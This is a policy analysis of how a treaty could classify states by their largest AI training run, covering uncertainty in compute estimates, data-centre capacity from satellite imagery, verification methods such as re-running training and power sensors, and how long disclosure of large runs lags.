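Epoch AI rates the figures in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative and attaches a 90 per cent interval to each rating. The table shows the range of estimates that would leave it unclear whether a run exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the interval around the estimate contains the threshold. The last column shows how long a state's largest run would take to grow through that range at about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for leading language models.

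| Rating | Error, either way | Undecided range (FLOP) | Time to grow through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 years |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 2.9 years |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 years |

The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten, it would not establish that the run had passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and marks the estimate as high-precision. That run would still be above 10²⁶ if the estimate were three times too high. But Epoch AI could be that precise only because xAI and Elon Musk had talked publicly about the hardware. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is much less certain, and it describes estimates of this kind as typically Speculative. A factor of 31 either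 way gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶, which contains 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Many models have no usable figure. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10²⁵ and listed another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that most of the compute figures in circulation are indirect estimates like these. Coverage has since got worse. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half the notable models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. She notes that the companies have the numbers, because regulators require them.

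A largest-run trigger also has a problem that a law about individual models doesn't, because the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a state has hosted ten runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, so its true score is half of a 10²⁶ threshold, and outsiders estimate each run separately, with errors that follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. If 90 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of three of the truth, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 10²⁶ is about 80 per cent. If 90 per cent are within a factor of ten, the chance is about 98 per cent. The effect is smaller in practice because analysts use the same assumptions for many models, so their errors are partly shared. Even so, the treaty body shouldn't simply take the highest published estimate as a state's score.

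### A data centre gives only a ceiling

Governments that don't trust published figures can look for the buildings. Analysts usually state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 of them and a developer uses them all for 90 days, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 35 per cent utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run comes to

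100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the developer uses half the site for 30 days, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁵, a sixth of the earlier figure of 2.7 × 10²⁶. The building looks the same from above in both cases, but only the larger run would move the state past a threshold of 10²⁶.

The total could exceed even the higher number. Running for 180 days would double it, and also switching to 8-bit arithmetic could double it again, to about 1.1 × 10²⁷. The developer could raise it further by combining the site with another one.

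A large data centre is not necessarily used for training. Epoch AI, which maps AI data centres from satellite images and permits, notes that developers may also use them to experiment or to serve customers. It generally counts buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia to run existing models, and has no current plans to train there. If DeepSeek keeps to this plan, the site will add nothing to China's score.

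Outsiders may also not know who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. VNET, the company the campus is named after, has said that it handles work related to training.

A developer could narrow the range of outside estimates by publishing how much of its computing capacity goes to each use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measurements for the public to follow, and gives a snapshot from inside the company. A breakdown by use wouldn't reveal the size of the largest run, because a company can use the same amount of training compute on one run or spread it over twenty.

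Capacity is more useful for ruling states out. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 670 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the assumptions above, and few developers would tie up their chips for that long. If a state had no larger site and no way of linking several, the treaty body could leave it in the lower tier with some confidence, provided the body knew it had found all the state's sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it leaves out more than half.

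### Huawei's site at Horinger

With a good deal of effort, outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of a single site. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment in November 2026. Epoch AI combined satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, Huawei's statements, and estimates of which chips Huawei could obtain and how efficient they are.

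Epoch AI treats a building as in use when its structure is complete and satellite images show the coloured smears left by spinning cooling fans. In March 2026 it saw what looked like water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so it didn't count Building 4 as fully operational. By May the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside. The table tracks the site's growth and gives the size of a 90-day training run if it used the whole site, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation.

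| Date | New evidence | H100-equivalents | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 19,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars outside | 41,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 81,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| December 2026 (projected) | Local government notice about Building 2, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
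| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 under construction | 141,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

The date when Horinger became able to host a run of 10²⁶ FLOP depends on the assumed length of the run. For a 90-day run, the date is May 2026. Building 1 alone could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 176 days, while the whole site as it stood in August would reach only 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days.

The buildings are also in separate zones, with Building 1 in the west and Buildings 4 and 5 in the south. If no fast network connects the zones, the largest 90-day run would have to fit in the southern buildings, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The chips are also uncertain, though Epoch AI believes they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch AI measures capacity in 8-bit operations, so the last column assumes that the Ascend chips, like the H100, work half as fast in 16-bit.

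The chip type also matters when estimating capacity from electricity. By the formula above, without the allowance for cooling, 170 megawatts would run about 133,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents for the same power. An analyst who knew the power supply but wrongly assumed Nvidia chips would have overstated the site's capacity by almost two thirds.

None of this shows whether anyone has trained a large model at Horinger. Chips give off heat both when they train a model and when they run one for customers, so the fans turn in either case. Images can support an estimate, to within some months, of when China acquired the means for a run of a given size at this site, but a largest-run trigger depends on whether the run took place.

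The ceiling is uninformative about the United States for the opposite reason. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only seven per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 35 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, so almost any serious training run there would exceed the threshold.

### The test of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of the compute used to train leading models, because developers don't publish the true figures. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed enough for a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by the company's chief science officer, gave the history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, posted about compute on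 X at almost the same time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet that relays both disclosures, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that many took far less. McCandlish wrote that people outside the company tend to overestimate the figures.

Neither of them gave totals for individual models, so nobody can calculate how far off any particular estimate was. The disclosure is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their size.

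Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10²⁵, both marked Speculative. Those models came out in 2025, so the disclosure doesn't directly contradict either number, and an interval of a factor of 31 around the Opus figure would include almost any plausible value. But the reasoning behind the Opus figure now looks weaker. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵, and argued that Opus 4, being larger and newer, was almost certainly a bigger run, perhaps comparable with Grok-3. If most of Anthropic's models were still below 10²⁶ a year later, its runs had not grown as steadily as Epoch AI assumed.

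Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 between its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios. It extrapolated from past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 releases don't exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. One company's statement can't refute a forecast about the whole industry, but Anthropic is among the few developers that could have supplied many of those 30 models.

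*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) opened a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong and noted a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training and RL. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum, replied by explaining where his own estimates had probably gone wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models started from a pretraining run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

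His method used the price of the model. He assumed that chips serving customers reach 60 to 70 per cent of their theoretical performance, and that assumption, together with a plausible profit margin, implied a model using about 650 billion weights per token. He also assumed 120 training tokens for each of those weights. If r is the number of tokens per weight, then D = r × P and the formula becomes

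C ≈ 6 × r × P²

With r at 120 and P at 650 billion, the estimate is 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now thinks that the chips reach perhaps 40 per cent utilisation when serving customers, that the model uses about 450 billion weights, and that r was 60. Those values give about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Halving r halves the estimate. Because the estimate depends on the square of P, reducing P by less than a third cuts it by a further factor of 2.1. The error in P came from a guess about how busy the chips are when serving customers, which has nothing to do with training.

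He also now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, rather than 8-bit as he had assumed. This doesn't affect a total calculated from P and D, but it changes the hardware the run would need. Because each chip works half as fast in 16-bit, his estimate of the number of chips fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

Nesov's new numbers are also a guess. He had several assumptions he could adjust and only one fact to fit, an upper limit that applies to most models. Many other combinations of assumptions would also give a figure below 10²⁶. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining their models after the first version, which would make a fixed ratio of tokens to weights unsafe to assume. As with Opus, he cut his estimate for a frontier model that Anthropic might train in 2027 by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷, which shows how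 one analyst's errors can skew estimates for a whole series of models in the same direction.

The word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves open whether the company's largest run exceeded 10²⁶, which is what a largest-run trigger would need to establish. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having taken more than that. Whether they did would not affect the United States' classification at that threshold, since Grok 4 alone puts the country well above it, but it would decide the tier of a state with a single leading developer. Nesov's old and new estimates for the same models are on opposite sides of 10²⁶, and a treaty body that had relied on the old one would have moved such a state to a higher tier by mistake.

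Outsiders could also miss the largest run altogether if its model is unreleased, because the model has no public price and they can't run their own benchmarks on it. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic chose to plot them.

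## Can a state's declared figure be checked?

A treaty could require every government to declare its state's largest training run and to cooperate with checks on the figure. Unlike outside analysts, inspectors could then examine developers' records, visit data centres and question staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run and the size of a party's computing resources among the claims such checks could cover.

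Suppose the threshold T is 10²⁶ FLOP and a government declares a largest run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is claiming that the declared run took that much compute and that no other run in the state took more. Inspectors can confirm the first claim by studying one developer's work, but to confirm the second they have to account for every group of chips in the state that could have performed a larger run.

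Checks matter most for states that declare a figure below the threshold T. A government gains little by overstating its figure, unless it wants the prestige of the upper tier, so the treaty body could accept most declarations above T without checking them and place those states in the upper tier. Without a look-back window, a state's score could never fall, so nobody would have to check it again. The United States and China could probably be classified this way. Inspectors could then concentrate on states with fewer chips, which is easier than policing a cap on training everywhere.

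### What exists and what doesn't

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence that could help rival states check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human sources with little preparation, but states will probably be able to circumvent the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

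Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed verification methods. The table gives the status of the main checks.

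| Check | Status | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales records exist; a treaty-wide register is a proposal | Who owns how many chips, and where |
| Site inspection | Possible now, given access | Number and type of chips at a site |
| Site electricity meters | In use | Power drawn over time |
| Sensors on chips | Under development | Whether the chips' behaviour fits the declared work |
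| Cloud billing records | In use | Chip-hours, chip type and network layout |
| Workload logs for outside auditors | Proposed | Chip-hours and purpose of each job |
| Partial re-running | Under development | Whether the declared training produced the declared model |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up | Staff reports that a declaration is false |
| Chips that report their own use | Basic counters exist; tamper-resistant meters need research | Operations performed |

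### Confirming the declared run

The most direct way to confirm a run is to repeat parts of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. If inspectors have these copies, the data and the code, they can choose stretches of training at random, repeat them on chips they trust and check whether the resulting weights roughly match the saved ones.

This confirms a FLOP total indirectly, by confirming the number of weights, P, and training tokens, D. Pretraining a model that uses 300 billion weights for every token on 44 trillion tokens takes 6 × P × D, or about 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating one per cent of that would take 1,000 H100s about 27 days, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation.

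Reinforcement learning adds work for inspectors, because they must also confirm that the model generated the declared attempts. To do this, they have to repeat inference (running a trained model), but identical inputs do not always produce identical outputs. Re-running also covers only the stages that the developer lists. If the treaty counts failed runs, inspectors need other evidence about them, because the final model may contain nothing from those runs.

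According to Baker and colleagues, this method still needs better tests for data and code prepared to mislead the inspectors, and a computing cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call the shared cluster "a tall order".

Records of chip use are a separate check on the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable today, because cloud companies already track chip-hours, chip types, power and network traffic for commercial reasons. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips may have no bills.

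Suppose the declared run used 40,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation. It should have taken 67 days and drawn about 56 megawatts. If the site's meters show a 56-megawatt draw for 120 days, the chips could have performed another 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining 53 days. The developer may have been serving customers during that time, but if the extra work belonged to the same run, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the state would belong in the upper tier.

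Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of such extra work: declared jobs that took longer than they should have, power use higher than the jobs required, and physical signals that don't match the jobs described. Inspectors can only infer the number of operations the chips performed from these measurements, so the margins of error could be large. The measurements work best where a small amount of undeclared computation doesn't matter.

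Governments are also starting to collect better electricity data for their own purposes. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more. The survey would replace estimates of their power use with data from each site. A megawatt supplies about 700 H100s, so the survey would cover sites far smaller than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is likely to need. But annual figures would not separate the electricity used by a 67-day training run from the rest of the year's use.

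Sensors on the chips can give more detail. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported a figure from a laboratory test. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip, using a sensor around the cable, and fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities, idling and inference.

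The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings that contained training, including training Kimpson disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors who monitored 100,000 chips separately would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine signals from many chips. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

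Kimpson's sensor detects that a chip is training but doesn't count the operations. It would therefore be most useful in a state that declares no large-scale training. In the state with the declared run, training is permitted, and inspectors need to know how much took place.

Chips that report their own use would come closest to measuring C(r). The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest of three possible designs against a determined opponent. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

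Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing about four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Even a perfect meter would give only a raw count of operations, including the recomputation that the European Commission lets developers leave out. Matching those operations to particular runs would also require a log of the jobs.

Staff can expose a false declaration without any new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer who worked on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would notice a declaration of 8 × 10²⁵. Many people might be able to do this. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, without counting everyone who builds and maintains the data centres. Nobody knows how many would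 speak up, and as AI systems take over more engineering work, fewer people will know the details of each run. A whistleblower is also more likely to reveal that a figure is wrong than to supply the correct one.

### Ruling out a larger run

Evidence about the declared run, however good, can't show that nobody in the state trained a larger model. To rule that out, inspectors have to start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart divide the work into steps: finding the chips, excluding those that could not support a large run, and showing that the rest were not used for one.

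About 9,200 H100s running for a year could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, and about 4,600 could do so in 8-bit. If a state had fewer than 4,600 H100-equivalents and no run lasted longer than a year, the treaty body could leave it in the lower tier without checking what the chips were used for. This limit should apply to the state's total number of chips, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. For many small states, verification would require only a chip count.

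Inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that the chips stay there. It is harder to be sure that the list of sites is complete. The narrow supply chain for chips makes this easier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates packaging. They argue that a treaty could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Inspectors would then have to search for unregistered chips only once, when the treaty began.

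That first count would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not name. About 37,000 H100s, fewer than one chip in 500, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Governments could improve on Epoch AI's count with sales records and inspections, but even a count covering 99 per cent of the world's chips would miss enough for several such runs. A higher T would make the gaps less serious.

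In a state with enough chips for a large run, inspectors also need to know how the chips were used. They can treat this as a ledger:

unexplained FLOP = what the chips could have performed − verified work − verified idle capacity

It might seem enough for the unexplained amount to be less than T, but some of it could belong to the declared run. To keep a state in the lower tier, the treaty body needs

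unexplained FLOP < T − M(s, t)

where M(s, t) is the declared largest run. In the example, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the state has 60,000 H100-equivalents, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors would have to explain about 88 per cent of it. The closer a state comes to the threshold, the more complete its account has to be.

Baker and colleagues also warn that small gaps in different parts of the account can add up to a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as allowing only half the limit for unexplained use of known chips and half for unknown chips. In the example, each part of the account could then have a gap of at most 10²⁵ FLOP.

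A treaty with a largest-run trigger therefore still requires counting chips. A rule based on a state's total computing capacity would need only the chip register, while a largest-run trigger also needs an account of what the larger clusters were used for.

This account is especially demanding because the treaty would allow some training. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) writes that checking that training stays below a set number of FLOP is arguably harder than checking that chips only run permitted models, though a FLOP limit has the advantage of letting some training continue.

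The treaty would also need a rule for when the evidence remains unclear. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. An AI treaty could put a state in the upper tier for refusing inspection, a milder consequence than an accusation of cheating. But it shouldn't do the same to a state that cooperates fully and still can't explain every chip-hour, because small states with poor records would then have the duties meant for the largest developers.

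### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Companies could supply part of the ledger themselves. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, proposed a system for this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). AI companies would regularly report how they use their computing capacity, and third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The auditors would check that the chips they can see did what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see.

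*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing capacity that goes to research on more capable models. A company would record every job run on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research and development jobs, it would also record the code and datasets. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose.

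The company would then publish the share of capacity that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, with the estimated error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 64 per cent of capacity goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent goes to customers and 7 per cent is idle. They suggest that companies first make these disclosures under California's SB 53 and later move them to a channel with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial reports.

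To apply a largest-run trigger, an auditor would need the database, not just the published shares, because only the database would list individual jobs, which the auditor could group into runs. The database would also record whether inference fed into training, which would help separate reinforcement learning from work for customers. The auditor would still have to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They believe additional auditing measures could keep the error to about six per cent even under that pressure. This figure comes from their own analysis of how the measures would perform, not from working audits. In the version posted on the AI Futures Project's blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are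 "not very confident in any given detail".

If the figure is right and means that auditors could miss six per cent of a company's computing capacity, then at a company with a million H100-equivalents they could miss about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a run above the threshold. This would rarely affect a state's classification, since a state with a company that size would almost certainly be in the upper tier already.

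In the example state, which has 60,000 H100-equivalents, a six per cent error comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, half the permitted gap of 2 × 10²⁵. The error would exceed the gap if the state had more than about 124,000 H100-equivalents, or if it had 60,000 and a larger run could have lasted more than six months. So even if auditors kept the error to six per cent, they could settle the classification of a state with a modest number of chips, but not that of a state with more chips that was just below the threshold.

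### How much a declaration gives away

Developers would resist a treaty that made them publish their models' total training compute, because rivals could compare each total with the model's test scores and judge how efficient the developer's methods are.

A largest-run trigger doesn't depend on the exact total, so the government could declare only whether the state's largest run had reached T. This answer would distinguish between two possibilities, whereas a figure accurate to about ten per cent would distinguish between roughly 72 for a run that took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. In a state with many developers, a "yes" also wouldn't reveal which of them had done the run.

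A yes-or-no answer about whether a training run exceeds a threshold still reveals something about its size. Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, which was enough for Vladimir Nesov to revise his estimates. In a state with one leading developer, the answer applies to that developer's largest run. If the treaty had several thresholds, or one that changed each year, successive answers would narrow the range of possible sizes.

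Inspectors need the weights, the data and the code to re-run training, even if the declaration itself is short. This material is worth far more to a rival than the FLOP total, so Baker and colleagues would put it in a cluster that both sides secure. The inspectors would provide and protect the chips so that they could trust the result, and the inspected state would control everything that left the building. Only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out.

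*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, in which the only output is a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. It would rely on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring for security, so neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment. Nobody has yet built such a system for a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using specialised monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

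Security features in today's chips offer a partial version of this. With Confidential Computing, a chip can run an agreed test on encrypted data without showing the data to the test's author. The UK AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so a government might accept them for a test with a friendly partner but not for its most valuable models.

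An enemy could use the chip register's list of data centres to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The researchers also consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. A government could therefore let inspectors count its chips fairly openly and keep the evidence about individual runs inside the shared cluster.

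## How long after a run would a treaty body learn of it?

The disclosure lag is the time between a run passing the threshold T and the treaty body finding out. If the treaty body waits for companies to release their models, the lag will usually be several months. During that time the state has the wrong duties, and its developers may already have started a larger run. Requiring earlier reports could cut the lag to weeks, or let the treaty body learn of a run before it starts.

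### The timeline of one run

Suppose T is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer reserves chips in July 2026 and starts pretraining on 1 January 2027, at a steady 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Pretraining takes 120 days and post-training another 60. The developer then tests the model and uses it internally for 60 days before releasing it. Outside analysts need 30 days to publish an estimate of the run's compute, and the state has 60 days to contest it.

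| Event | Date | Days after crossing T |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reserves the chips | 1 July 2026 | −234 |
| Pretraining starts | 1 January 2027 | −50 |
| Run passes 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 February | 0 |
| Pretraining ends | 1 May | 70 |
| Post-training ends, internal use begins | 30 June | 130 |
| Release | 29 August | 190 |
| Published estimate | 28 September | 220 |
| Formal reclassification | 27 November | 280 |

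The state moves up about nine months after it crosses the threshold. Faster analysts and a shorter procedure would help only a little, because 190 of the 280 days pass before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Nothing visible happens on the day a run crosses T. A nine-month run that proceeds at a steady speed and ends at five times T would cross T a fifth of the way through, in its second month, and continue for another seven. A model can also cross T after its release if the developer keeps training it, in which case customers would see only a new version number.

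### Dates for real models

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, without disclosing the training compute. The secondhand reports behind Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP appeared in July 2023 and gave a training time of 90 to 100 days. If the run went at a steady speed, it passed 10²⁵ FLOP, now the EU's threshold, around the start of July 2022. The public therefore got a usable but unofficial figure about a year after the run crossed that threshold.

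Meta published the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B much more quickly. It said in April 2024 that the model was still training, then released the model and the compute figure in July, so the figure came out at most about three months after training ended.

The gap between training and release is less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic released the model in June 2024 and a revised version in October. If Amodei meant the June version, the gap was roughly two to five months.

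Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* cites GPT-4's seven-month delay and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI kept secret for ten months. It adds that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, probably because competition has increased. A treaty body can't count on this continuing, because a company that wanted to slow down or keep its best model for its own research would lengthen the delay again.

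Frequent releases also make it harder to tell when a run took place. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June, and 机器之心 reports the same pretraining loss, 0.250, for both. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) takes this as confirmation that the two models share one pretraining run. If so, an analyst who dated the run from the June release would place it at least two months too late.

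### Training runs are getting longer

If a rule required a report only after training, the delay from the start of training would also include the length of the run. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate uses 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released.

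Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer that starts early has to commit to older chips and methods. A developer that waits can do more with each month of computing, but has fewer months left before its deadline. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the yearly rate of improvement, measured as a natural logarithm. If the chips and methods stay fixed once the run starts, the amount of useful training completed by a given deadline is proportional to

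L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithmic progress triples what a given amount of computation achieves each year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year for the same money. That gives

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90 per cent interval around that limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the longest runs reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If they reach it in May 2027 and their length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would last about seven and a half months in December 2026.

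Faster progress in methods would make long runs less attractive. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same formula would give a limit of 5.7 months. More recent hardware data lower the original limit only to about eight months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives annual hardware gains of 1.49-fold since 2023.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* objects that hardware improves in jumps and that most runs are too short to overlap with the next generation of chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that assuming smooth improvement is a simplification but doesn't expect it to change the result much. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for stopping. The limit is best treated as a rough guide to how late an end-of-training report would be. For a nine-month run that crosses T in its second month, the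 report would arrive more than seven months after the crossing, even without post-training.

### Models that outsiders had not seen

In late 2026 two companies each published charts of pretraining loss (lower is better) that included unreleased models. The charts gave an unusually direct view of how far public information can fall behind. The table uses Anthropic's figures as 机器之心 reports them. Its last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

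| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, the best released model | 9 November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a release date of 9 November. The company had had a model with a lower loss and a higher score since September.

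The August model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, since its loss is almost the same. In that case, the three months between them were the ordinary interval between pretraining and release. It may also have been a separate model that Anthropic decided not to release, in which case a treaty body would never have learned of it under a rule that required reports at release.

OpenAI published its chart first, on 22 November. Its chief scientist explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the decision to publish took some consideration because the chart gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes the further gap between OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761), and the internal one (0.732). These losses aren't comparable with Anthropic's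 figures because OpenAI measured them on its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's released models and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI's gap of 0.029 is a little over two months of progress. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, it would have been about 16 months.

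Another commenter on Seth Lifland's page estimates that Anthropic's public models are two to three months behind its internal ones. The commenter calculates that the gap of about seven points in early December equals three and a half months of progress at the recent pace of two points a month.

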